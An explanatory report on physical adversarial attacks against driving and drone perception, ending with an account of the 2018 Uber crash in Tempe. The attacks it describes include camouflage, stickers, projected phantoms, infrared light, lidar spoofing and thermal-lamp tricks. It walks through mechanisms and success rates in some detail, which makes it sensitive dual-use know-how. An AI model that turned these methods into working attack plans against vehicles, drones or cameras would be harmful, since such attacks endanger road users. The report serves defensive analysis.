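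A shadow that makes a classifier misread a traffic sign in one frame may not matter to a car that sees the sign in many frames. MohajerAnsari, Salarpour and colleagues (2025), in *Attention-Aware Temporal Adversarial Shadows on Traffic Sign Sequences*, therefore counted an attack as successful only if the classifier misread at least a set number of frames in a sequence. By that measure, attacks succeeded on 52.3 to 87.5 percent of the sequences, depending on the type of shadow and the number of frames required. The sequences came from GTSRB, a standard collection of German traffic sign images, so the models were tested on recorded images.

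### A car painted to disappear from six cameras

Many newer driving systems combine the pictures from several cameras into one internal map of the surroundings, seen from above, and look for cars and other objects on that map rather than in each picture separately. A small patch on one side of a car has little effect on such a system, because the cameras also see the rest of the car. *Towards Effective and Transferable Physical Camouflage against Multi-View BEV-based 3D Perception* (Lyu, Zhou and colleagues, October 2026) describes a pattern that covers the whole car.

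They designed it in a driving simulator, where they could record each scene twice, with and without the car. In simplified form, the search reduces

L = average of |B(with car) − B(without car)|

where B is the list of numbers that the network stores for each place on its map. The average covers only the area around the car. If L reached zero, the map would be the same as if the car were not there. The restriction to the car's surroundings is essential, because the car takes up only about 3 percent of the map. Without the restriction, the detection score in simulation barely moved, from 0.618 for normal paint to 0.612. With it, the score fell to 0.191.

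For the physical test, Lyu and colleagues covered a full-size Audi with the printed camouflage and recorded it with six cameras on a purpose-built platform. They collected 150 samples each of the car in normal paint, an older camouflage and the new one. The attacker had full access to one model, BEVFormer-base, and assumed only that other models build the same kind of map. The success rate was the share of cases in which a model detected the car in normal paint but not in camouflage. The new camouflage had a success rate of 49.6 percent on BEVFormer-base and an average of 51.18 percent on three other models. The older camouflage had rates between 29 and 43 percent on the four models.

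The test counted the car as "not found" unless the overlap between the predicted box and the car's true position was at least half of the total area the two covered. A box of the right size but a third of a car's length too far forward would just meet that limit. Some of the failures may therefore have been misplaced boxes, which could still make a car brake. The test also did not include an ordinary bold pattern for comparison, so part of the effect may come from any unusual paint, although a driver behind this Audi would notice the pattern and still recognize a car.

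### From a fooled model to a fooled vehicle

In the experiments on stop signs, worn signs and the camouflaged car, the researchers fed recorded pictures to a model, and no vehicle acted on the model's output. A car could still stop because its map included the stop line or because it had recognised the sign in a few earlier frames, but a driving system without such safeguards could let the error affect braking. Tests on complete vehicles, including those already on sale, are needed to measure how often a fooled model leads to a wrong manoeuvre.

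The success rates are also easy to overinterpret. The 15 positions in the stop-sign test were not a random sample of views, and even if they had been, 15 successes out of 15 would be compatible with a true rate as low as 78 percent (95 percent confidence interval). A hundred photographs of one turtle show how one network classifies one object from many angles, but they are weak evidence about other objects or networks. Because the rates come from attackers who searched for failures, an insurer cannot use them to estimate how many signs a car will misread in a year.

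For an engineer who has to defend a system, though, even one repeatable failure is informative. These experiments showed that distance, changing angles and camera noise cannot be relied on to protect recognisers on the road, as it was reasonable to hope before 2017. An attacker with full access to the model is stronger than most real ones, but the make-up worked without that access, and the camouflage worked as well on unknown models as on the known one. A failed attack is weaker evidence than a successful one, because a better design may succeed later, as it did with the stop signs and the detectors.

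## Do such attacks work on products in use?

An attack that works on a research model may fail on a commercial car, because outsiders cannot inspect the car's sign-recognition network and the car can use a sequence of frames before it shows the driver a speed limit. Wang and colleagues made the first large measurement across several vehicle models. Before that, the few researchers who had checked this each tested a single vehicle model, and some did not say which.

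### Thirty tests on four car models

The researchers tested how four car models recognized stop signs and 25-mile-an-hour speed limit signs. They estimated that these models account for at least 33.2 percent of such systems sold in the United States in 2023. To avoid exposing a vulnerable product, they published a list of five models, one of which they had not tested. They used three published attacks, including the sticker method that Eykholt and colleagues had tried on a small network. They designed the patterns on two open detectors, YOLOv5 and Faster R-CNN, and relied on them also working on the cars. All 30 combinations they tried on the cars were attempts to hide a real sign.

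Some attacks succeeded every time against one car's recognition of one type of sign. But they did not work reliably on other cars or on the other type of sign, and the overall success rate was much lower than earlier papers had reported for research models.

The low average should not reassure the owner of an affected car, because somebody without access to the car's software made a pattern that reliably defeated one of its functions. But an attacker cannot assume that a pattern will work on any given car, and would have to buy or rent the target model to find out. The researchers tested only on sunny afternoons, in light they kept between 25,000 and 30,000 lux, so the rates may differ at dusk or in rain.

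The researchers' university, UC Irvine (2025), announced that such attacks could also make nonexistent signs "appear out of nowhere" to some vehicles. The researchers did not test fake signs on the four car models, so this claim goes beyond what they measured on products.

### Why a fake sign is easier than a hidden one

Wang and colleagues think one major reason for the low success rates is that the cars keep a detected sign in memory until they have passed it. To hide a sign, an attacker must therefore prevent detection throughout the car's approach, while a fake sign has to be detected only once.

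Suppose the car examines n frames on its way to the sign. An attack hides a real sign in any one frame with probability h, or makes a false one appear with probability a. If the frames are independent,

chance of hiding the sign throughout = hⁿ

chance of faking a sign at least once = 1 − (1 − a)ⁿ

If the camera captures 20 frames during an approach, an attack that hides the sign 90 percent of the time in each frame hides it for the whole approach only about 12 percent of the time. An attack that fakes a sign 10 percent of the time in each frame gets a false sign into memory about 88 percent of the time. To hide a sign on nine approaches out of ten, the attacker would need a success rate of 99.5 percent per frame.

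Treating the frames as independent is a simplification. At 30 frames a second, 20 frames last two thirds of a second, and neighbouring frames show almost the same picture, so successes and failures come in runs. If each attack either succeeded on all 20 frames or failed on all of them, the hiding attack would work 90 percent of the time and the faking attack 10 percent. Real rates should lie between these figures and those for independent frames. A car may also wait for several matching frames before it registers a sign, which would make faking harder and hiding easier.

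The paper's metrics, SysHA for hiding attacks and SysAA for appearing attacks, measure success against the whole system instead of in single frames. On these metrics, the gap in success rate between faking and hiding a sign can reach 93.8 percentage points or more. Five independent frames are enough to produce a gap of that size: if each attack has a 50 percent chance in each frame, faking succeeds 96.9 percent of the time and hiding 3.1 percent. Wang and colleagues also found that the older metrics, which ignore memory, can be wrong by about 50 percentage points. For cars with this kind of memory, many published success rates may therefore be too high for hiding signs and too low for fake ones.

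### Tape on a speed limit sign

The best-known earlier test on a product was an 18-month project by the computer security company McAfee, published in 2020. Its researchers also began with a research model, making stickers that fooled their own classifier, which read signs through a webcam. They then showed the altered signs to a 2016 Tesla Model S and a 2016 Model X. Both cars had Tesla's hardware pack 1, with a Mobileye camera system built around the EyeQ3 chip. Four stickers on a 35-mile-an-hour sign made the camera read it as 85.

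The researchers started with elaborate patterns of stickers and removed the stickers one by one, but the misreading continued. In the end they needed only a strip of black tape about two inches (5 centimetres) long, which lengthened the middle stroke of the 3. Many people who saw the sign did not notice the change.

When the driver double-tapped the cruise-control lever, the car took the misread 85 as its new target speed and began to accelerate. The driver braked well before the car reached that speed. According to McAfee, this was possible only with the first version of that cruise-control feature.

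McAfee told Tesla and Mobileye about the problem about three months before publication. Both were interested but had no plans to fix the existing system. Mobileye said its newer cameras handled such cases, and in a very limited test by McAfee, a 2020 vehicle with the latest camera did not misread the sign. Tesla's newest cars at the time no longer used Mobileye cameras and did not appear to read signs at all. McAfee described the work as highly academic and told Claims Journal that the issue was not a serious risk to motorists (*Electrical Tape on Sign Tricked a Tesla Into Speeding in a Test*, 2020).

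### Stickers on the road and projected pedestrians

Lane keeping depends on a different kind of recognition, finding the painted lines on the road. Tencent Keen Security Lab's *Experimental Security Research of Tesla Autopilot* (2019) describes how stickers on the road surface led a Tesla Model S on Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, into the lane for oncoming traffic. The car ran software version 2018.6.1. Three small stickers were enough, according to CyberScoop's *'Small stickers' were enough to trick a Tesla's autopilot*. The lab also turned on the windscreen wipers by showing the car's camera a specially designed image on a television. It steered the car with a gamepad too, but did so by breaking into the car's computer, so that test is not evidence about recognition.

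Tesla replied that the lane test was "not a real-world concern", because a driver can override Autopilot at any time with the steering wheel or brakes and should always be ready to do so. That is a fair description of the product, but the argument holds only if the driver is attentive, so it does not apply to a car without an attentive driver. Tesla added that it had never seen a customer affected by any of the research in the report.

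Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues (2020), in *Phantom of the ADAS*, used light instead of stickers. Their attacks use what they call phantoms, flat images from a projector or screen that a car treats as real objects. A Tesla Model X on Autopilot braked when they projected a picture of a pedestrian onto the road, and it stopped in the middle of the road when they inserted a stop sign into an advertisement on a digital billboard. They tested two generations of Tesla's hardware, HW 2.5 and HW 3, and the Mobileye 630, a separate driver-assistance unit, which gave false notifications about projected signs.

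The attackers needed no access to the software and no special pattern. They projected an ordinary picture of a person, which a driver can see is only light on the asphalt. Nassi and colleagues suspect that Tesla's software followed a cautious rule of braking for anything the camera recognised as an obstacle, even when other sensors did not detect it. If so, making the car more cautious would not by itself remove the weakness.

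Kaspersky's *Tesla and Mobileye autopilots duped by "phantoms"* gives exposure times of about 125 milliseconds for the Mobileye unit and 400 for the Tesla, but the Tesla figure is uncertain because the researchers' own website gives 125 milliseconds for a Tesla in one place. At 60 kilometres an hour, a car travels about 2 metres in 125 milliseconds and 7 metres in 400. If the Tesla's threshold was 400 milliseconds, it needed roughly 12 frames at 30 frames a second, which fits the idea that the system requires some agreement between frames before it reacts. Even 400 milliseconds is a very short time for a driver to notice anything on a billboard.

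Nassi and colleagues kept both companies informed by e-mail over several months. Tesla declined to comment on the findings, according to Vumetric's *Tesla Autopilot Duped By 'Phantom' Images* (2020).

All three projects used hardware and software that are now years old, so we cannot infer from their results how current models would react. But the projects do show that a recogniser's mistake can affect a production car's acceleration, steering or braking.

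### Newer attacks on driving systems

Some driving systems and robots judge distance with a stereo camera, which has two lenses side by side. The camera looks for the same point in both pictures and measures how far it has shifted:

distance = focal length × spacing of the lenses / shift

If a stereo camera has a focal length of 1,000 pixels and lenses 12 centimetres apart, a point 10 metres away shifts by 12 pixels between the two images. But if the object has stripes that repeat every 4 pixels, the camera may match a stripe with its neighbour. A shift of 8 pixels would put the object at 15 metres, and a shift of 16 pixels would put it at 7.5 metres.

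Bhupathiraju, Ishizue and colleagues (2026), in *Illusion of Depth*, used simple repeating patterns to control the distance that such cameras report. They tested two commercial cameras, the ZED2 and the Intel RealSense D435. On the ZED2, they could make an obstacle appear up to 20 metres farther away or 12 metres closer. In a driving test, half a second of the attack triggered emergency braking in a widely used autonomous driving framework. The researchers did not test a production car, and they tried speeds of up to 40 kilometres an hour only in a simulator.

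Attackers can also try to change a car's route instead of interfering with its braking. In *Beyond Crash*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2026) put a screen on the back of a car driving ahead of the victim car. A rear camera tracks the victim, and the pattern on the screen changes if the victim does not turn as intended. In a simulator, the victim ended up at the attacker's destination on 34 of 39 routes. The attack is meant to keep the victim driving normally and obeying traffic rules, so passengers may not notice the new route. The physical version used a small model car, and the driving programs came from research. It is unknown whether the attack would work on a commercial robotaxi.

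Written instructions on signs have worked on research systems too. The Decoder describes an attack called CHAI, by Luis Burbano and others, in which a sign that read "Turn left" made a driving model start a turn while pedestrians were crossing, even though the model recognised them. In another test, a drone tracking program called CloudTrack misidentified a civilian car with a "POLICE SANTA CRUZ" sign as the police car it was searching for. Attacks on CloudTrack succeeded 95.5 percent of the time.

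### Drones that follow people

The strongest recent evidence about products comes from camera drones. Many consumer drones can follow and film a person, and some American police departments use drones with this ability to track people. The tracking program compares each new frame with a reference picture of the person and draws a box around the best match. The drone keeps its distance by flying forwards or backwards until the box returns to its original size.

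*FlyTrap* (Xie, Fakih and colleagues, 2025) exploits that rule with a patterned umbrella. Suppose a person 12 metres away fills a box 120 pixels tall. The person opens the umbrella towards the drone, and the tracker locks onto a part of the pattern that is only 60 pixels tall. The drone reacts as if its target had moved twice as far away. It flies forward until the box is 120 pixels tall again, which happens at 6 metres. Ordinary umbrellas mostly did not disturb the trackers.

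The researchers tested three drones in ten flights each. The DJI Mini 4 Pro started at 12 metres and came within 9 metres, the range of a net gun, on six flights. On three of those it came within 6 metres, but it never crashed. The DJI Neo and the HoverAir X1 are lighter and follow from about 2 metres. The Neo came within half a metre, close enough for a crash or a blow from the umbrella, on six flights, and the HoverAir did so on eight. Ten flights per drone give only rough success rates. The 95 percent confidence interval is 26 to 88 percent for six successes and 44 to 97 percent for eight.

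Xie and colleagues also report a 100 percent success rate at luring a drone to within 9 metres, for four tracking programs to which they had full access. This result is weaker than it sounds because, for safety, a person carried the drone forward by hand until the box reached its original size. Some trials also began inside the 9-metre limit, since starting distances ranged from 6 to 12 metres. Two umbrellas with a nested pattern met a more demanding standard, bringing the drone within half a metre in every trial. The pattern gives the tracker ever smaller areas to follow as the drone comes closer.

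Only one umbrella fooled all three commercial drones, and its pattern looked roughly like a standing person. The nested patterns did not work on the products. In tests on recorded video, patterns like the successful umbrella's scored an average of only 13.1 percent against tracking programs that the researchers had not designed them for. The scoring was strict, since a box shrunk to half its size in every frame would earn only about 50 percent. Even so, few people would have predicted from that score that the umbrella would bring down a HoverAir on most flights. A low transfer score between research models is therefore weak evidence that a product is safe.

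An umbrella is also easy to carry without attracting attention. In a survey of 200 Americans, 78.6 percent saw nothing odd in an umbrella on a dry day, and 5.9 percent found this pattern suspicious. The team reported the problem to the manufacturers before publishing. Shaoyuan Xie, the lead author, told UC Irvine (2026) that the use of such drones in public, security or police work should be reconsidered. The university also notes that someone being stalked with a drone could use the umbrella to get rid of it.

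### Surveillance cameras and military targets

Outside driving and drones, the public evidence is mostly anecdotal. In August 2026 a security researcher covered a Toyota Yaris with an AI-generated pattern meant to confuse Flock's roadside surveillance cameras. Carscoops' *A Hacker Wrapped A Toyota And Flock's Cameras Couldn't Tell* (2026) presents the effect as fact in its headline, while Benchmark.pl's *Nakleił na Toyotę Yaris "pelerynę niewidkę". AI nie wiedziała, co widzi* (2026) attributes the claim to the creator of the project, called noRecognition. The camouflaged Audi described earlier makes the claim plausible, but it remains unconfirmed without a count of how often the cameras missed the Toyota with and without the pattern.

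A well-known military story comes from Paul Scharre's book *Four Battlegrounds* (2023). Engineers working for DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, had trained a detector on Marines walking around in front of it. They then challenged eight Marines to approach it undetected, and all eight succeeded. Two somersaulted towards it, two hid under a cardboard box, and one disguised himself with branches from a fir tree.

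A human guard would have found a walking cardboard box suspicious. The detector had presumably learned to recognise people from how they look when walking, and its training had not covered moving boxes. The Marines only had to guess what the engineers had left out, and needed neither access to the software nor an optimised pattern. However, Scharre retells the story from an official's account and gives no error rates for the detector. We also do not know whether the same trick would work on its successor.

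Satellite pictures from 2023 showed car tyres on the wings of Russian bombers, and observers at first disagreed about their purpose. In 2024 Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, explained the tyres by saying that many computer vision models have difficulty identifying an aircraft with tyres on its wings. Her explanation is plausible, because tyres break up the outline and surface that a recogniser has learned. But it is an official's interpretation of what the Russians were doing, and it does not show that tyres caused a weapon to miss a bomber.

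Armies have good reasons to keep both successes and failures of this kind secret. If an air force learned that its missiles failed to recognise aircraft with tyres laid on top, it would retrain the recogniser on pictures of such aircraft and tell nobody, and the other side would try something else. The public record is therefore a poor basis for estimating how often military deception works.

### Has anyone been hurt?

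No crash or injury outside research has been publicly traced to such an attack on a recogniser. Tesla's statement about its customers dates from 2019 and concerned only the Tencent research. The researchers who studied phantom attacks wrote around 2020 that nobody had yet encountered one outside research. In the tests on moving cars, the drivers expected the error and were ready to brake.

This is only partly reassuring, because few people have looked systematically. Khan and colleagues conclude in their 2026 survey that attacks on vehicle perception have yet to be comprehensively evaluated in changing real-world conditions. Some attacks would also be hard to detect afterwards. Unlike a sticker on a sign, a projected image of a pedestrian leaves nothing at the scene, so an investigator without the car's camera recordings might blame the sudden braking on a fault.

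Attackers may also have had little reason to try such attacks. Someone who wants to cause a crash at a junction can steal the stop sign, which also affects human drivers. The incentive will grow if many driverless cars run the same software, because one successful pattern could then work on all of them.

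## What do sensors register that people do not, and do extra sensors help?

A driver who looked carefully could have seen the tape, the projected pedestrian or the patterned umbrella. Other attacks give a driver almost nothing to notice, because a car's sensors respond to light, radio waves and heat that people cannot perceive. These sensors also miss things that are obvious to a person.

### What each sensor measures

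People cannot see infrared light, which begins at a wavelength of about 760 nanometres. *The Spectrum Strikes Back* (Kühr, Yildirim and colleagues, 2026) explains that ordinary camera chips respond up to about 1,000 nanometres and record this near-infrared light as red, purple or magenta. If someone shines an infrared lamp at a car's camera from in front of a stop sign, the driver sees a normal sign, but the camera image may show a bright magenta patch on it.

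Many cameras also read a picture line by line instead of all at once. If reading all the lines takes 33 milliseconds, a lamp that flashes 500 times a second goes on and off about 16 times in that period. People see steady light, but the picture can contain about 16 bright bands. *Invisible Optical Adversarial Stripes on Traffic Sign against Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) applies this effect to road signs.

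Lidar fires laser pulses in many directions and times their return:

distance = speed of light × delay / 2

If a lidar pulse echoes back after 200 nanoseconds, it has hit something 30 metres away. According to *Towards Robust LiDAR-based Perception in Autonomous Driving* (2020), each echo adds one point to a three-dimensional "point cloud", with a position and a brightness. Lidar works in the dark, but clean glass lets most of a pulse through and a mirror deflects it. A lidar may therefore report open space where there is a glass door, which a person would notice from its frame or handle.

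Radar uses radio waves and works in fog and rain. Movement towards the car raises the frequency of the echo, so radar can measure speed directly. Khan and colleagues, whose April 2026 review covers 48 studies of attacks on vehicle perception, note that radar separates directions less finely than cameras and lidar do. If a radar can only separate directions at least 2 degrees apart, two objects 100 metres away must be about 3.5 metres apart to appear as two, so a pedestrian standing beside a parked car may not appear as a separate object.

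Thermal cameras record the long-wave infrared radiation that warm objects give off, so they can detect a person in complete darkness. But Bhupathiraju, Xie and colleagues (2026) point out in *The Heat is On* that these cameras measure relative differences in temperature, so a pedestrian's brightness in the image depends on what else is in view.

### Invisible light on road signs

Kühr and colleagues built a small fan with infrared lamps on its blades. When it spins in front of a sign, the lamps draw two wedges or a disc of light that only a camera records. They filmed a stop sign and a German 30 km/h sign from 5 to 20 metres away and counted how many frames two classifiers misread.

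When the fan was 30 centimetres across, ResNet-50 misread the stop sign in at least 99.7 percent of frames at every distance. A newer network, ConvNeXt, misread it in 41 to 100 percent. The speed limit sign was harder to attack at close range. The classifiers misread it in only 2 to 17 percent of frames at 5 metres, but in 41 to 100 percent at 10 metres and beyond. A car that stores signs may therefore have stored the wrong one before it is close enough to read the sign correctly. With the lamps off and the blades still spinning, both classifiers read every frame correctly.

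The attack works only on cameras without an infrared filter. It also fails in bright daylight, because each exposure must last at least one turn of the fan. The researchers tested classifiers on recorded video and did not test a commercial car.

Infrared lasers and torches can also cause recognisers to misread signs. *Invisible Reflections* (2024) reports that attacks using infrared laser light reflected off signs succeeded in at least 80.5 percent of outdoor tests with a moving vehicle and infrared-sensitive cameras. In *Targeted Physical Evasion Attacks in the Near-Infrared Domain*, Zimmer, Lachnit and colleagues (2025) used an infrared torch to project a pattern from a transparent film. Their equipment cost less than 50 dollars, and they could choose which wrong sign the recogniser reported.

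The risk this poses on the road depends on the camera. Khan and colleagues say that automotive cameras have filters that block light above roughly 700 nanometres, so an attacker would need a far more powerful laser. But Kühr and colleagues note that some driver-assistance systems use infrared-sensitive cameras to see better at night. A filter would protect those cameras but reduce their night vision.

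### False echoes and missing cars

A lidar's receiver picks up laser pulses from other sources as well as its own. If an attacker's pulse arrives before the real echo, the lidar calculates too short a distance and adds a false point. *Navigating Threats* (2024) describes a device that can create as many as 4,200 false points, enough to form the shape of a car.

*You Can't See Me* (2022) explains how an attacker can remove an object from a lidar's point cloud. The attacker sends strong pulses timed to look like echoes from very close to the lidar. For each direction, the lidar keeps the strongest echo, so the false one replaces the real one. The lidar then discards the false echo because it is nearer than the minimum accepted distance, which leaves a hole in the point cloud where a pedestrian should appear.

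Newer lidars vary the timing of their pulses at random, which defeats attacks that depend on predicting that timing. Some also mark their pulses with a "fingerprint", probably a particular gap between two pulses. *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle* (Sato, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that gets past this protection by firing so many pulses that some match the gap by chance. Rapid firing overheats the attacker's laser, so the attack uses the lidar's scanning pattern to decide when to let the laser cool. On three commercial lidars, it removed over 96 percent of the points in a 20-degree-wide window. A stronger fingerprint would need more laser pulses, which could harm people's eyes or shorten the lidar's range.

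Earlier experimenters had attacked the lidar of vehicles moving at no more than 5 kilometres an hour. Sato and colleagues used an infrared camera to detect a car's lidar flashes and aim at it from 110 metres away. When the car was travelling at 60 kilometres an hour, an older flooding method hid an object from the lidar in at least 96 percent of attempts until the car was 20 metres away, which is about the distance it needs to stop when braking hard. The new method hid the object every time, but only until the car was 40 metres away.

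They also attacked a vehicle driven by the Autoware program, which then crashed into a mock car. According to Sato and colleagues, this removal test was run at 5 kilometres an hour, at night on a private road, so it showed only that missing points can cause a collision at walking pace.

Software has difficulty repairing the damage. *Neural Reconstruction of LiDAR Point Clouds under Jamming Attacks* (2026) explains that a flooded point cloud is close to random noise, and proposes working from the full waveform of the returning light instead. Detectors that combine several frames can also carry false points into later frames. *ATLAS* (2026) provides more than 460,000 point clouds with simulated attacks, based on 195 recorded drives, for studying this problem.

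### A reptile lamp beside the road

Bhupathiraju and colleagues attacked thermal cameras with a 20-dollar ceramic lamp made for terrariums. It gives off heat but no visible light, and reaches 240 °C. Their main attack exploits the way the camera turns thousands of raw heat levels into the 256 brightness levels of an ordinary image. In many scenes this amounts to

brightness = 255 × (I − coldest) / (hottest − coldest)

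multiplied by a constant for the camera, where I is the raw value at a pixel. Suppose the raw values in a scene run from 6,500 to 7,500 and a pedestrian measures 7,300. Leaving out the constant, the pedestrian's brightness is 204. If a lamp raises the hottest value to 14,000, it drops to 27, although the pedestrian is as warm as before.

With one camera, the lamp reduced a pedestrian's measured brightness by 91 percent from 2 metres away and by 50 percent from 20 metres. The researchers then drove a car at 40 kilometres an hour towards a pedestrian standing beside the lamp. Three detectors missed the pedestrian in every image from a FLIR Boson camera and in 43 to 78 percent of images from an XK-C130 camera.

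These detectors used thermal images alone. In a related night test, the researchers also set the Boson's contrast limit so that the flaw would appear, so the result is a poor guide to how often it would occur on its own. But at one typical setting, 19 percent of the images in a standard driving dataset naturally met the conditions necessary for the flaw.

A lamp can also make a false pedestrian appear in thermal images. Thermal cameras recalibrate every few minutes by estimating their own noise and subtracting it. If a hot, human-shaped source is in view before recalibration, the camera keeps subtracting that shape after the source is gone. On a car moving at 40 kilometres an hour, this produced false pedestrians in at least 92 percent of images with the most susceptible camera and at least 55 percent with the least susceptible. But the attacker must first keep the lamp half a metre to 3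 metres from the camera for several seconds or longer, for example while the car waits at a traffic light.

Engineers can repair this kind of flaw. When the researchers changed the contrast step to ignore spikes of heat, one detector again found the pedestrian in 96 to 100 percent of images.

### Combining the sensors

Sensor fusion should limit such errors, because a lamp that blinds a thermal camera does not affect an ordinary one. In early fusion, a network combines the raw data, or simple features extracted from them, before detecting objects. In late fusion, each sensor has its own detector, and another program matches the detectors' lists of objects, for example by checking whether a lidar box overlaps a camera box.

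Late fusion needs a rule for when sensors disagree. Suppose a camera and a lidar each miss 10 percent of pedestrians, independently. If the car brakes when either sensor reports a person, it misses 1 percent. If it brakes only when both do, it misses 19 percent. Braking on either report also causes more needless stops, because a false alarm from one sensor is enough to trigger it.

Early fusion has no separate lists to compare, and one bad sensor can dominate the result. Bhupathiraju and colleagues tested two networks that combine thermal and ordinary images. They added heat effects to recorded thermal images and left the ordinary images unchanged. Human-shaped reflections in the thermal lens made one network report a false pedestrian in up to 98 percent of cases and the other in up to 91 percent. Both networks had pedestrian detection scores of at least 0.94 out of 1 before the contrast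 attack, which lowered one score by 0.80 and the other by 0.31. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) warns of the same danger at night or in glare, when designers often give thermal evidence more weight.

Researchers have tested sensor fusion far less than single sensors. Of the 48 studies that Khan and colleagues reviewed, seven attacked fusion systems, and only about four of those manipulated several sensors together. Fifteen of the 48 included real-world tests. Some authors recommended fusion as a defence against the attack they had just demonstrated, without testing that defence.

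Khan and colleagues propose a combined attack that uses an infrared laser against the camera and false points against the lidar. They tested it only in simulation, by pasting a pedestrian into a recorded street picture and adding a matching cluster of lidar points. The model detected a pedestrian with a score of 0.74. This is weak evidence for the attack, because a system should detect a pedestrian when both sensors supply realistic signals of one. The simulation assumed that the attacker had already produced those signals on a road, which is the difficult part. The pasted picture may also have had no effect, because the model was PointPillars, which the paper describes elsewhere as a lidar detector.

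### How often do two channels fail together?

Suppose a camera channel and a lidar channel each fail once in 10,000 demands, where a demand is an occasion on which the car must detect something. If the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10,000 × 10,000, or 100 million, demands. Now suppose that 1 percent of each channel's failures come from a cause that disables both:

joint failure = 0.01 × 1/10,000 + (0.99 × 1/10,000)² ≈ 1/1,000,000

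Two channels are still 100 times better than one, though the first calculation overstated the improvement by a factor of 100. A third channel would add almost nothing if the same cause disabled it too.

A one percent overlap between the channels' failures corresponds to an error consistency of about 0.01, which is far too small to detect with a few hundred images. Even a test with a million demands could miss it. Each channel would fail about 100 times and both together about once, with a 37 percent chance of no joint failure at all. To show with 95 percent confidence that joint failures are rarer than one in 100 million demands, engineers would need about 300 million demands with no joint failure.

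Channels can fail together even if they share no parts. Suppose heavy rain accounts for 1 percent of demands but half of each channel's failures. Even if the two fail independently within each kind of weather, they fail together about once in 4 million demands, 25 times as often as multiplying their overall failure rates suggests. Fog has a similar effect on cameras and lidar because both depend on light, so radar is a more useful addition to either in fog. Gaps in training data can also cause shared failures. If neither network was trained on recordings of an overturned lorry, both may miss one. An attacker can also make the failures coincide by targeting both sensors.

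### Cameras alone, or several kinds of sensor?

Carmakers disagree about whether the extra sensors are worth having. Weißenberg (2026), in *Kamera gegen Sensorfusion*, reports that Tesla relies on cameras alone, while Waymo and most other makers combine many types of sensor.

Supporters of camera-only cars argue that people drive mainly by sight, on roads built for human eyes. Cameras are cheap and record fine detail, and a car needs them anyway to read signs and see the colour of traffic lights. Each added sensor needs calibration and a rule for what to do when sensors disagree, which creates new ways to fail. The thermal study supports this last point, because false heat led the combined networks to report people who did not appear in the ordinary pictures.

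The comparison with human drivers is weaker than it sounds, because a camera does the job of the eyes but doesn't replace the brain that interprets what they see. A camera system has to estimate distance from images, and simple stripes shifted one stereo camera's estimate by up to 20 metres. Lidar measures distance directly, so it would register only flat asphalt where a projected image of a pedestrian made a Tesla brake. To fool both sensors, an attacker must manipulate two physical processes at the same place and time. The small number of such attacks suggests that this is difficult, although Khan and colleagues say the cost of the equipment is also a reason there are so few.

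Waymo's more than 200 million driverless miles show that a car with several kinds of sensor can work at scale. We cannot infer from them how much the lidar contributed, because Waymo also uses detailed maps and a separate guard. Comparing Waymo's crash rate with Tesla's would not isolate the lidar's effect either, as long as the cars drive on different roads and many Teslas have a driver ready to take over.

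Weißenberg adds that neither design recognises unusual situations reliably. Extra sensors help least when a car has measured an object well but cannot identify it. The Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018 had lidar and radar as well as cameras, yet its software kept changing the label it gave her.

The case for using several sensors in a driverless car is still stronger, because darkness and flat images cause camera errors that do not affect lidar. The size of the benefit depends on the fusion program. Engineers can measure it by replaying the same recorded drives with one sensor's data removed, and then with that sensor's data falsified. A car may pass the first test and fail the second, because a missing signal is easier to ignore than a convincing false one.

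## What goes wrong when nobody is attacking?

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Nobody had tampered with the car or the road. The street was dry and lit, and the car carried a lidar, eight radars and eleven cameras, none of which reported a fault. The sensors detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, but the recognition software never identified her as a pedestrian.

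### Tempe, second by second

*Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (National Transportation Safety Board, 2019) reconstructs the approach from the car's data. The car was travelling at about 72 kilometres an hour. Its program used the label "other" for unknown objects.

| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle (from radar) | None |
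| 5.2 | Other (from lidar, as in all later rows) | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's path |

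The program predicted an object's path from its earlier positions and a goal that depended on its label. For a vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane, the goal was normally to follow that lane. An "other" object had no goal, so the program assumed it would stay where it was. Whenever the label changed, the program stopped using the earlier positions. It then had only one position, which isn't enough to calculate speed or direction, so it repeatedly treated a woman walking steadily across the road as if she had just appeared.

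A stable label would not have been enough if it was wrong. At 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the label had lasted long enough to provide some history, but the program was designed to predict that vehicles and bicycles would follow their lane, so it predicted that she would stay to the car's left. If it had labelled her a pedestrian throughout, it might have predicted from her speed that she would cross, but it would still have had no goal for her, because it assigned none to pedestrians away from a crosswalk.

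These errors left too little time to brake. The software could brake at no more than 7 metres per second squared, and could increase its braking by only 5 metres per second squared each second. Within those limits, a car at this speed needs about 42 metres to stop, so the program had to predict the collision roughly 2.1 seconds ahead, but it did so only 1.2 seconds ahead.

The next failure was in planning. Uber's engineers had worried that false alarms would cause violent braking, so they designed the software to delay braking for one second when a collision was too close to avoid within the limits. The delay gave the software time to check the hazard, or the operator time to take over, but the software did not alert the operator during it. When the second was up, the collision was still unavoidable within the limits, and the engineers had not designed the software to brake hard just to soften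 an impact. With 0.2 seconds left, it sounded an alert and began to plan a gradual slowdown.

The test car switched off Volvo's own emergency braking whenever Uber's system was driving, because the two systems' radars used the same frequencies and the brake unit could not rank competing commands. Volvo simulated 20 variations of Herzberg's movement. Its factory system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 16 kilometres an hour in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

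That left the operator as the main safeguard. She had spent 34 percent of the driving time looking down towards where she kept her phone, and she looked there again from about six seconds before impact until one second before. The NTSB concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It named her distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's poor risk assessment and poor supervision of operators among the contributing factors.

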